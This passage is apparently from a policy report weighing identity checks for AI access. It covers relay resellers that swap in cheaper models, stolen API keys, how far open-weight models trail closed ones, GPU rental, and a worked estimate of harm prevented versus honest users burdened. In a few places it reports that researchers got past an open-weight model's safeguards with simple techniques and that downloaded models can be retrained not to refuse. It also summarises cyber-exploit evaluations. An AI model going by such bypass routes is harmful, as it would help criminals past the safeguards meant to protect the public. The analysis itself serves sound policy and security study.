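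They then tested eight models on each of three popular services, or 24 combinations. Their identity test sent carefully chosen questions to each service and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through all three services. The researchers did not test the other 14 services in this way, so those might be better or worse.

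*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, found a lower rate of substitution, flagging 7 of 28 models offered on six platforms. The two audits covered different services and used different tests, so the lower rate does not show that relays now substitute models less often.

Fang and colleagues' test uses questions about facts obscure enough that different models give different answers, but familiar enough that a particular model keeps giving the same answer, which is sometimes wrong. The team collected such questions for each official model, measured how often the model disagreed with its own earlier answers, and flagged any relay that disagreed with those answers significantly more often. In controlled trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions of a model in the same price range or cheaper, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

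Bad goods can wreck a market if buyers cannot tell them from good ones, as happened in Gallo and colleagues' experiment with failed deliveries. But using Fang and colleagues' test to check a relay's model costs only about $0.67, even for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, once somebody has prepared the questions. *Real Money, Fake Models* reports that independent testing sites have already appeared. A relay can still switch models after passing, so a buyer would have to repeat the test, but a regular customer could afford to at that price.

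Buyers also risk losing the service altogether. Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time the CISPA team finished its paper. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, and only one service had a valid company registration in China, so a customer whose service disappears may have nobody to ask for a refund.

All this must put some people off, but it clearly has not stopped the trade, partly because the prices are so low. Okta's *free tokens for sale* reports discounts of 70 to 90 percent, and a student who pays a tenth of the official price may not mind if the service fails now and then. Substitution could matter more to someone planning an attack, who would get less capable help if they paid for the best model available and unknowingly got a cheaper one. But some of the answers in the CISPA tests scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official model's, so a substitute can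 also comply more readily with harmful requests.

### When the verified customer is the victim

Some relays sell access they have stolen. In April 2026, a software architect received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had never authorised, and an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anybody stopped the fraud. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports both cases and says such incidents are increasing.

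A KYC rule does very little to stop people from using stolen API keys. Suppose a dentist opens an AI account, shows her passport and passes the selfie check. A thief later gets hold of her API key and sells its use to thirty strangers. The AI company has genuine identity documents and a working payment card, but only for the dentist. If one of the strangers asks for help with malware, police who trace the request through the company's records will be led to her.

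The check might even make her account more attractive to thieves, since an account that has already passed is worth more if new ones become harder to open. Abuse would then shift from false registration to account theft, which would harm honest customers.

Resellers can also get access without taking a key. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that they abuse free trials, sometimes use stolen credit cards, and in some cases pass their customers' questions through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. In the chatbot cases too, the AI company may have checked its customer properly, because its customer is the business that runs the chatbot.

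Criminals also search for unprotected AI systems on a large scale. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems set up by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. One group of attackers scanned for exposed systems, while others checked them and sold the access. Since the systems were decoys, the count measures how actively attackers search, not how much access they get.

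Protecting keys better would help more here than tightening the sign-up page. An AI company can let customers cap their spending, and a default cap of $500 would have saved the architect $24,500. It can also warn customers when use jumps and limit a key to the network addresses where it is normally used.

### The price of an account, and how long it lasts

A reseller who cannot steal or fake an account has to pay someone to open one. How much this raises the cost of access depends on how much use the reseller gets out of the account:

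added cost = price of a verified account ÷ value of its usage before a ban

Suppose a verified account costs $30. If the buyer gets $100 worth of AI use before the company closes the account, the account adds 30 percent to the cost of that use. If the buyer gets only $10 worth, it adds 300 percent. The table repeats this calculation for other hypothetical prices.

| Price of a verified account | Banned after $10 of use | Banned after $100 | Banned after $1,000 |
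|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $30 | 300% | 30% | 3% |
| $200 | 2,000% | 200% | 20% |

Closing an account after half as much usage has the same effect as doubling its price. A strict identity check therefore achieves little if monitoring is slow. A $200 account that lasts for $1,000 of use adds only 20 percent to the cost of that use, while a $5 account that the company closes after $10 of use adds 50 percent. An AI company also has more control over how fast it detects resale than over what people charge to lend their face and passport.

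The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much verified accounts would have added to the cost of copying Anthropic's models. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. If an exchange was worth five cents at official prices, which is only a guess, each account delivered about $33 of use, and paying $30 per account would have added about 90 percent to the cost of that use. The true percentage could be far lower, because the relays' accounts also served other customers and a single long programming request can cost much more than five cents. Replacing a network of 20,000 accounts at $30 each would cost $600,000, which a large AI developer could afford but many relay owners could not.

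Relays' discounts leave them little room to absorb such costs. A relay that sells at 80 percent off gets $20 for every $100 of use, so it would need $150 of use from a $30 account to recover its price, even if the use itself cost the relay nothing. If the AI company closed accounts after $100 of use, the relay would lose money on them and have to raise its prices. Bargain hunters would presumably leave first, because they can buy from the AI company directly. A programmer in Shanghai might pay more than the official price because he can't buy directly.

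This calculation doesn't apply to stolen accounts, because a stolen account costs the relay whatever it cost to steal. An identity check doesn't change that cost, but spending caps and alerts reduce what the thief can get from each account.

As with phone-verified accounts, a large percentage increase in cost matters little to someone who needs only one account. A person who wants $2 worth of help with a crime and has no relay to use would pay an extra $30, which is a 1,500 percent increase but still a small sum. Requiring verified accounts would therefore put more pressure on distillers and relays than on a determined individual, who would be affected mainly if relays became more expensive or harder to find.

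### The market is older than the identity checks

The 80,000 relays are not proof that identity checks fail. People were already buying from resellers before the checks began, because the AI companies did not serve their country or charged too much. The CISPA team first found unofficial services in conference papers from 2024. OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents a year later.

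Those are still the main reasons, though Willison notes that some buyers want data for distillation, and Okta also lists a degree of anonymity as a motive. SOCRadar, another security company, describes the customers as professors, students, developers and hobbyists. No survey gives the proportions, and security companies know more about sellers than buyers, but none of these accounts suggests that most customers intend harm. *Real Money, Fake Models* does not treat using such a service as misconduct in itself, but it objects when researchers attribute results to a model they may never have used.

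Because the relays already exist, people who refused an identity check could switch to them more easily than if they had to build a supply chain from nothing. But a check in countries where the models are legally sold would affect different people from the relays' current customers. Someone in Ohio who doesn't want to show a passport can open an account today without one, so he has had no reason to learn about relays, and he may not trust a Chinese-language website with his money.

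If AI companies admitted verified researchers and students from the countries they now exclude, relays could lose many of the harmless customers who make misusers harder to detect. The companies are unlikely to do this, because Anthropic excludes China for national security reasons and a verified student could still pass the model's answers to a company that was copying it.

The US government went furthest in June, when its order restricting foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everybody. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The commentary argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable models. That is plausible, but there seem to be no public figures on how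 many users switched to those companies in the meantime.

### Should the United States go after the resellers?

Feldman argues that these resellers are breaking the law and that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. Many advertise openly, which would help investigators find them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues more broadly for government action, warning that American capabilities copied by Chinese developers could end up in military and intelligence systems. Private companies can close accounts, but they cannot impose sanctions or arrest anyone.

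Other illicit trades suggest where such action might work. The relays that Team Cymru studied most closely ran on servers rented from American companies, which have to obey American courts. Prosecutors can use existing law to charge people who sell stolen keys or pay with stolen cards. Sanctioning a reseller could make foreign exchanges and cloud companies wary of serving it, as sanctions seem to have done with the Russian stablecoin A7A5.

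Enforcement is difficult because many sellers and most of their customers are in China. A reseller in Beijing who takes yuan through a Chinese app has little to fear from an American court, and the Chinese government is unlikely to help while it rejects the accusations about distillation. It could act if it wanted to, because such sellers also break China's own rules on AI services, according to *Real Money, Fake Models*. But resellers have occupied six offices in one building, which suggests they do not expect a raid.

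The number of sellers is another problem. Anyone can run the free software, most operators hide their names, and only some of the 457 host networks are American. Removing a few relays would mostly help their competitors, just as arrests of drug sellers and booter owners seem to have helped theirs.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects to the principle because Washington calls it fair use when American companies train their models on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train theirs on American models' answers. This is a good objection to treating distillation as theft, and it could make other governments reluctant to cooperate. It is a much weaker objection to prosecuting people who run up a $25,000 bill on someone else's account, which is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers.

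Prosecutors would probably do best to start with stolen access and bulk account suppliers. Theft cases would have clear victims and would not target students who only wanted a cheaper chatbot. Account suppliers may also be fewer than relays. Of the 26 sponsors on the relay program's page, 15 sold access to models through relays and only two sold accounts. But that is one web page, and relays may well get accounts elsewhere or open their own. Nobody outside the trade yet knows whether a handful of wholesalers supply most relays, but if they do, arresting them would disrupt the trade more than closing relays one by one.

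## Can refused users turn to open-weight models and rented GPUs?

Refused users can turn to open-weight models, and most would fall only months behind, because the best of these models perform about as well as the best hosted models did three to ten months earlier, depending on who measures and how. Small open-weight models run on a gaming computer, where no company sees the requests, and large ones run on servers that many companies rent out. Last year's models are good enough for writing scam emails, but the lag still matters for breaking into well-defended computers.

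### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a refused user who could get only American models would face nearly twice the gap.

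Other estimates are mostly longer. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months on long tasks, which means the best closed models can handle jobs about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found one leading Chinese model about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

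Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to the gap a refused user would notice.

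A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much worse a model is at a particular job. The table shows some results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model in June, with three strong American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Harder science problems (public) | 74.5% | 83.0% |
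| Fixing software bugs (public) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits for known browser flaws (public) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two models perform similarly on science questions but very differently on exploits, which are programs that attack software by using a flaw in it.

CAISI ran these tests with some of the American models' safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on, so somebody planning a crime must often choose between a strong model that will probably refuse and a weaker one that probably won't. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They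 work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, also met little resistance when it tested earlier open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also usually train it not to refuse.

So an identity check denies a criminal little help if the hosted model would have refused the request anyway. It denies them more if the model's safeguards fail, or if a vetted-access programme has relaxed those safeguards for security professionals.

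### Which models do criminals use?

The best-known cases involve hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. That November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool against about 30 targets. Also in 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots marketed to criminals and found that one ran on xAI's hosted model, Grok, and the other on an open-weight model from Mistral.

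We can't use developers' threat reports to estimate what share of criminals use open-weight models, because developers find misuse by looking at their own traffic, and a downloaded model sends them none. The reports would still be full of cases involving hosted models even if most AI-assisted crime had already moved to private machines.

The 2025 cases are also dated, because criminals then gave up more by using an open-weight model than they would now. One advantage of a hosted model remains, which is that somebody else keeps it running. The 2026 findings about GLM-5.3, which came out in August, are from controlled tests rather than crimes. They show that switching has become more attractive, but not how many people have switched.

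### What fits on which computer?

Memory decides where a model can run. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the computer has to hold all of them:

memory for the model = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Users can round them to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with only a modest loss of quality. A model with 70 billion parameters then takes up about 35 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and one with a trillion takes up about 500 GB. Running the model also takes working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

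| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What could run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary recent laptop |
| 40 billion | 20 GB | A gaming computer with one top graphics card |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Two such cards, or an expensive desktop with plenty of shared memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight data-centre GPUs |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of the newest GPUs, or two older servers |

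The last row uses TechInformed's figure for the size of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Top gaming cards have 32 GB of memory, so a 70-billion-parameter model is slightly too large for one.

Owners of such a card can still run a good model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025, in a text preserved by Longterm Wiki, that a card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. No KYC rule for inference providers or GPU rental would apply to these owners. To cover them, a government would have to identify everyone who buys a graphics card, and millions of people already own one.

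The trillion-parameter models need a server, which few people have at home. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public site and tested it on cloud GPUs. A refused user could do the same or, more easily, pay a company that already runs the model. This is a large and lawful business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single hosting company processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

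Price is no obstacle either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts the cost of a long simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens at about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A company that hosts an open-weight model is an inference provider, so a KYC rule could cover it, and it can watch its customers as closely as a model's developer can. But it can't stop a competitor from offering the same model without checks. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, has slightly more control because the model's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it. In principle, Moonshot could use that agreement to demand identity checks. But the requirement doesn't apply to people who run the model for themselves, and as a Chinese company, Moonshot has little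 reason to enforce an American rule.

### Why training thresholds miss misuse

Several thresholds for overseeing AI depend on the computation used in training. Egan and Heim set theirs at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The EU places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise that to 10^26. Misuse takes far less computation than any of these thresholds.

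As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Active parameters are the ones that a model uses for a given token, and in many large models they are a small fraction of the total. For a model with 30 billion active parameters:

- one token takes 2 × 30 billion = 6 × 10^10 operations
- a million tokens take 6 × 10^16 operations
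- a training run of 10^26 operations is about 1.7 billion times as large

A million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. A leading data-centre GPU can do about 10^15 operations a second, and even at one percent of that speed it would process a million tokens in under two hours. AISI's simulated cyberattack used 100 million tokens, but the training run would still take about 17 million times as much computation.

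A user would have to generate about 1.7 quadrillion tokens to use up 10^26 operations on answers alone. The hosting company that handles 40 trillion tokens a day would reach that total in six weeks if all its models were this size, but none of its customers might ever come close. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because one low enough to catch a single extortionist would also catch ordinary users, such as students working on long essays.

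Even for training, the thresholds are outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold and little more than a quarter of Epoch's figure for GPT-4, although the newer model scores far higher. If the estimate is right, a threshold at GPT-4's level would have missed one of the best models available for download at the time.

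Cloud companies could instead try to infer what a customer is doing from how the job uses power, network connections and processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that identifies AI training this way with 95 percent accuracy. That figure comes from customers who weren't trying to hide, and nobody has systematically tested the software on those who are. Detecting misuse is harder still, because generating a fraudulent letter puts much the same load on a GPU as generating a cover letter.

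### Renting somewhere else

Most of the evidence on GPU controls concerns large Chinese companies that cannot import the best American chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says these companies use the chips in other countries instead. It cites reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the cloud company's previous hardware. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest models in Southeast Asia too.

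The committee, which relies partly on press reports, wants Congress to restrict these rentals. Export law did not forbid them, so the cases are not evidence that companies defeated an identity check.

An ordinary criminal needs far fewer GPUs than ByteDance. Few companies can supply 36,000, but a great many can supply eight for a weekend. A person who needs only one server has no reason to split work between providers, although inference is easy to split because different servers can answer different questions, unlike training, which is awkward to split because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

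*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways to check that buyers of AI chips obey the rules. One is to compare a customer's stated use for the chips with what its business does. Cloud companies could run the same check if the law covered remote access. The paper rates this check's effectiveness as low. It gives a medium rating to audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, and to stricter KYC checks that look for hidden owners.

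A check on declared use might catch a restaurant that orders 5,000 GPUs, but it would not catch a freelance programmer who rents one server "to run a chatbot", because his declaration would be true. Even physical inspections can fail. A 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors allegedly saw non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant.

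Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check people can evade can still be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. This is persuasive for a shipment worth millions, where faking a data centre takes money and accomplices, but less so for a $50 rental, where a refused user can go to another website.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An American rule that covered every machine in the country would reach most of the supply, which would help control the training of the largest models. But the other 28 percent is far more than all the world's fraudsters could use.

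No one seems to have measured how much misuse runs on smaller, foreign or decentralised GPU services, so how well they would serve refused users is a matter of judgement. Small rental companies are probably the easiest option, because they compete for customers who want to start quickly and they have fewer staff to check them. But they are open to pressure because they depend on banks, card payments and new chips. Rules are harder to enforce on foreign companies unless their own governments cooperate, although the United States can attach conditions to the chips it lets them buy.

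A decentralised market is software that matches people who have spare GPUs with people who want to rent them, often for cryptocurrency. There may be no company in the middle to check users' identities. But much of the hardware is likely to be gaming cards in different buildings, and a trillion-parameter model spread across home internet connections would be very slow. The owner of a machine may also be able to read what the renter does on it. For now, these markets are best suited to models small enough that a determined user could run them at home anyway.

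### Which misuses need the best models?

Fraudsters don't need rented GPUs. To pose convincingly as a bank or a lonely widower, they need fluent prose, which models small enough to run on a gaming computer have been able to write for some time. Victims' details and bank accounts to receive the money are scarcer, and identity checks at AI companies don't affect the supply of either.

The same is true of sexual images of real people or of children. Image generators are much smaller than the leading language models, and many run on one graphics card. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images offline. An identity check at hosted services could still put off a schoolboy who would use a website to undress a classmate but wouldn't set up a model himself. As with booters, that deterrence has some value,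 but it wouldn't stop committed offenders.

In July 2026, cyberattacks looked like the clearest case where using a frontier model made a difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

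The difference was starker on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models exploited an average of 20 flaws to run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the model had built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read the user's files and steal saved passwords.

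That result is alarming but narrower than it sounds. The model worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, which is usually easier than finding an unknown flaw. The simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones because no defenders were watching for intruders. Still, another open-weight model was breaking into Firefox for the price of a decent laptop three months after a leading one had failed all 41 Chrome tests.

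AISI estimated this summer that open-weight models trail the best models in cyber ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Defenders can do a lot in that time if they get the best model first. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Restricting access to the hosted model gave them time to fix vulnerabilities, even though comparable open-weight models followed within months.

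There is much less evidence on biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. But it measured whether the model complied and gave detailed answers, not whether those answers were correct. GLM-5.2's good science scores suggest that a refused user would lose little textbook knowledge by switching to it. A person trying to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and exam questions don't show how much a model helps with those.

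If the best models give important help with such work, a delay is less useful here than in computer security. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but people stay vulnerable to a virus until somebody develops and distributes a vaccine. Once an open-weight model is good enough to help, identity checks on hosted models can no longer keep refused users from getting that help. The months gained are useful mainly if governments use them to put other barriers in place, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

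## How much misuse would stop, how much would move, and at what cost to honest users?

Identity checks at every major AI provider might halve the number of people who misuse the models, but they would probably reduce the harm by less. In a simple calculation, the reduction in harm is 43 percent at first and shrinks to about 30 percent once people learn to get around the checks. Every input is an assumption, because nobody has measured any of them for AI. The calculation is mainly useful for finding out which unknowns matter and how many honest people a company would have to check for each unit of harm it prevents.

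### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse AI models in a year if nobody checked identities. Of these, 800 are casual users and 200 are committed. This split is loosely based on booters (DDoS-for-hire services), which lost most of their customers after the 2022 seizures. If a casual user does one unit of harm and a committed user does ten, the total is 800 + 2,000 = 2,800 units.

Every major provider then starts asking for ID. Assume that:

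- 60 percent of the casual users and 10 percent of the committed ones quit
- half of those who carry on move to weaker models, which halves the harm they do
- the other half keep the help they had, through a relay, a bought account or an account in their own name.

The quitters number 480 + 20 = 500, so the headcount falls by 50 percent. That leaves 320 casual and 180 committed users.

harm after the check = (casual users left × 1 + committed users left × 10) × (1 − share who move × harm lost by moving)

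= (320 + 1,800) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1,590 units

This is 1,210 units, or 43 percent, below the starting total. The casual quitters account for 480 of those units and the 20 committed quitters for 200. The remaining 530 come from people who carried on with a weaker model. Displacement therefore prevents more harm here than deterring the casual users does, although people often treat it as proof that a control has failed.

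Suppose all the casual quitters come back, perhaps because a friend tells them about a relay, and half of them end up on weaker models like everybody else. Harm rises to 1,950 units, still 30 percent below the start. In that case, the check keeps only 20 people out of 1,000 from misusing AI, and about three-quarters of its benefit comes from pushing the others towards worse tools.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

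| Input | Starting value | Fall in harm with a lower value | Fall in harm with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users who quit | 60% | 37% (if 30% quit) | 50% (if 90% quit) |
| Committed users who quit | 10% | 38% (if none quit) | 54% (if 30% quit) |
| Remaining users who move to weaker models | 50% | 24% (if none move) | 62% (if all move) |
| Harm lost by moving | 50% | 28% (if 10%) | 58% (if 90%) |
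| Harm done by each committed user | 10 units | 54% (if 3 units) | 37% (if 30 units) |
| Committed users among the 1,000 | 200 | 57% (if 50) | 37% (if 400) |

The two inputs about weaker models affect the result most, partly because their plausible ranges are wide. Point for point, committed users matter more. If another 10 percent of them quit, harm falls by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for another 10 percent of casual users, but committed users are also the hardest to deter.

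The check could be more than twice as effective against hackers as against fraudsters, because hackers may lose more capability when they switch models. A fraudster loses almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model, and if we assume the loss is zero, the check reduces harm by only 24 percent. Someone who needs working browser exploits may lose most of what the best hosted models offered, at least for a few months, and in that case the reduction is close to 60 percent.

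Averages like these are of little use for judging very rare disasters. If one of the 200 committed users is trying to make a pathogen, that person could do more harm than everyone else combined, and a 10 percent quitting rate means roughly a one-in-ten chance that this person gives up.

### Four designs compared

A check also affects honest customers. Suppose a million of them use the same providers as the 1,000 misusers. The next table compares four designs, assuming that ID for everyone reaches all the misusers, that the other three designs reach only some of them, and that those reached react as in the worked example. The figures for reach and for honest people checked are guesses.

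| Design | Misusers it reaches | Fall in harm | Honest people checked | Units of harm prevented per 1,000 honest people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID for everyone | All | 43% | 1,000,000 | 1.2 |
| ID only for the riskiest capabilities | 10% of casual users, 50% of committed users | 14% | 10,000 | 38 |
| Duties on resellers and clouds | 30% of both | 13% | 100,000 | 3.6 |
| Shared records of banned customers, with ID only for flagged accounts | 20% of both | 9% | 5,000 | 48 |

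Requiring ID from everyone prevents the most harm but also takes the most checks per unit of harm prevented. It takes about 30 times as many as checking ID only for the riskiest capabilities, so the guesses behind these figures would have to be badly wrong to reverse that order. It takes only three times as many as imposing duties on resellers, and that gap is too small to rely on.

**ID for everyone** is the only one of the four that reaches every misuser, including people whom nobody has flagged and who never ask for a restricted capability. It also gives investigators a name for every direct account and stops casual users from switching to a competitor. But compared with checking only for the riskiest capabilities, it takes 990,000 more checks to prevent 829 more units of harm, or about 1,200 checks per unit. If each check costs an honest person the equivalent of $5 in time, worry and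 risk, preventing each additional unit costs about $6,000. That is worthwhile if ten units are a ransomware attack on a hospital, but not if one unit is a teenager's prank. And if 2 percent of honest customers have no accepted document or refuse to show one, the rule makes 500 misusers quit but also shuts out 20,000 honest customers.

**ID only for the riskiest capabilities** is roughly the approach OpenAI has been moving toward in computer security. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The main attraction of this design is that it spares ordinary users the ID check. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous, and a fraudster or a stalker may never need one on the list.

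A vetted account is also well worth stealing. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, from Biometric Update, reports that since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme have had to log in with a secret stored in a physical device or go back to standard access. This should stop a thief who has only a password, but it can't stop a member from running requests for a friend. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for vetted companies and security professionals, that it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse.

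**Duties on resellers and clouds** would target the people who would otherwise keep the AI help they had. Added to ID for everyone, these duties might raise the share of remaining users who end up on weaker models from 50 to 75 percent, which would reduce harm by 53 percent instead of 43. However, only lawful resellers will comply. A relay operator in Beijing will ignore the rule, while a small firm in Leeds that resells cloud services will have to hire someone to check passports. If lawmakers extended the duty to every app built on an AI model, it would affect almost as many honest people as ID for everyone.

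**Shared records of banned customers** would leave nearly all customers unaffected and make bans more effective, since someone whom one company bans can currently open an account with another. But in the example, the companies flag 200 misusers and 5,000 honest customers, so 96 percent of the people they flag are innocent. If reviewers then mistakenly ban 2 percent of the honest customers, 100 people lose access to every major AI company, each because of one company's error. That would be hard to justify without a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Shared records also wouldn't stop a misuser who needed only one afternoon's help, because the ban would come too late.

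Checks for the riskiest capabilities would work well alongside shared records. Their effects overlap, so together they would reduce misuse by at most 22 percent. That is about half the reduction from requiring ID from everyone, but it would involve 15,000 checks on honest people instead of a million.

### What honest users stand to lose

A passport check creates a copy of the passport details that somebody can steal. In September 2026, IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks driving licences for bars, car-rental firms and cannabis shops, confirmed that hackers had accessed customer data on its cloud platform. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that a darknet market tied to Russia was advertising access to more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian licences. IDScan learned of the breach around the day a journalist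 reported it.

The company's own estimate is much lower, at 13 to 15 million stolen licences or more, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). That estimate may rise, because the investigation was continuing. Repeat visits could also explain part of the gap, since one person who goes to the same bar every Friday can generate dozens of scans.

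The scans stolen from IDScan could help people get past identity checks elsewhere, including at AI companies. The breach was not of AI customers' records, since IDScan mostly checks people at the door. A live selfie makes a stolen scan harder to use, which is a good reason to ask for one, but the company or its contractor then has to protect the selfie too.

Some honest people have no ID to scan. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* gives the latest estimate, 800 million, down from 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017. Many of them are children whose births were never registered, and others have no internet connection, so the number of AI customers without ID must be far smaller. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) notes that women are disproportionately affected, and UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*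 (2025) reports the same for rural and less educated people.

Digital IDs would not yet solve this, because about 2.9 billion people lack one they can use for online transactions. And Anthropic accepts only physical documents.

If the duties on resellers work, they will cut off honest users as well as criminals in countries that the AI companies don't serve. A student in Shanghai who uses a relay to get help with her thesis can't switch to a lawful account by verifying her identity, because the companies don't offer service where she lives. The worked example counts her loss as zero, so it understates the harm those duties would do to honest users.

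Some honest users may not ask sensitive questions if they have to identify themselves, and this harm is the hardest to measure. A nurse worried about her own drinking might ask a chatbot about it from an account with a made-up name, but not from one linked to her passport. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that people need to believe they are anonymous, as well as be anonymous, before they will speak freely. The nurse might therefore not ask even if the company promised never to look up her name. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with AI.

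### What do people use Tor for?

Whether privacy deserves this much weight depends partly on who wants it. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, by Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), is the best-known attempt to answer that question for Tor. They used data from Tor's entry nodes to separate users who connected to onion services, the hidden sites within Tor, from users who visited ordinary websites. They treated the first group as probably using Tor for harmful purposes and the second as probably harmless.

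On an average day in an average country, about 6.7 percent of Tor users fell into the first group. The share was 7.8 percent in countries rated politically free and 4.8 percent in those rated not free. Lindner infers in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that people under repressive governments more often use Tor to reach the ordinary web. Jardine told Inverse that the potentially harmful use is concentrated in liberal democracies, which already protect people's rights and host most of Tor's infrastructure.

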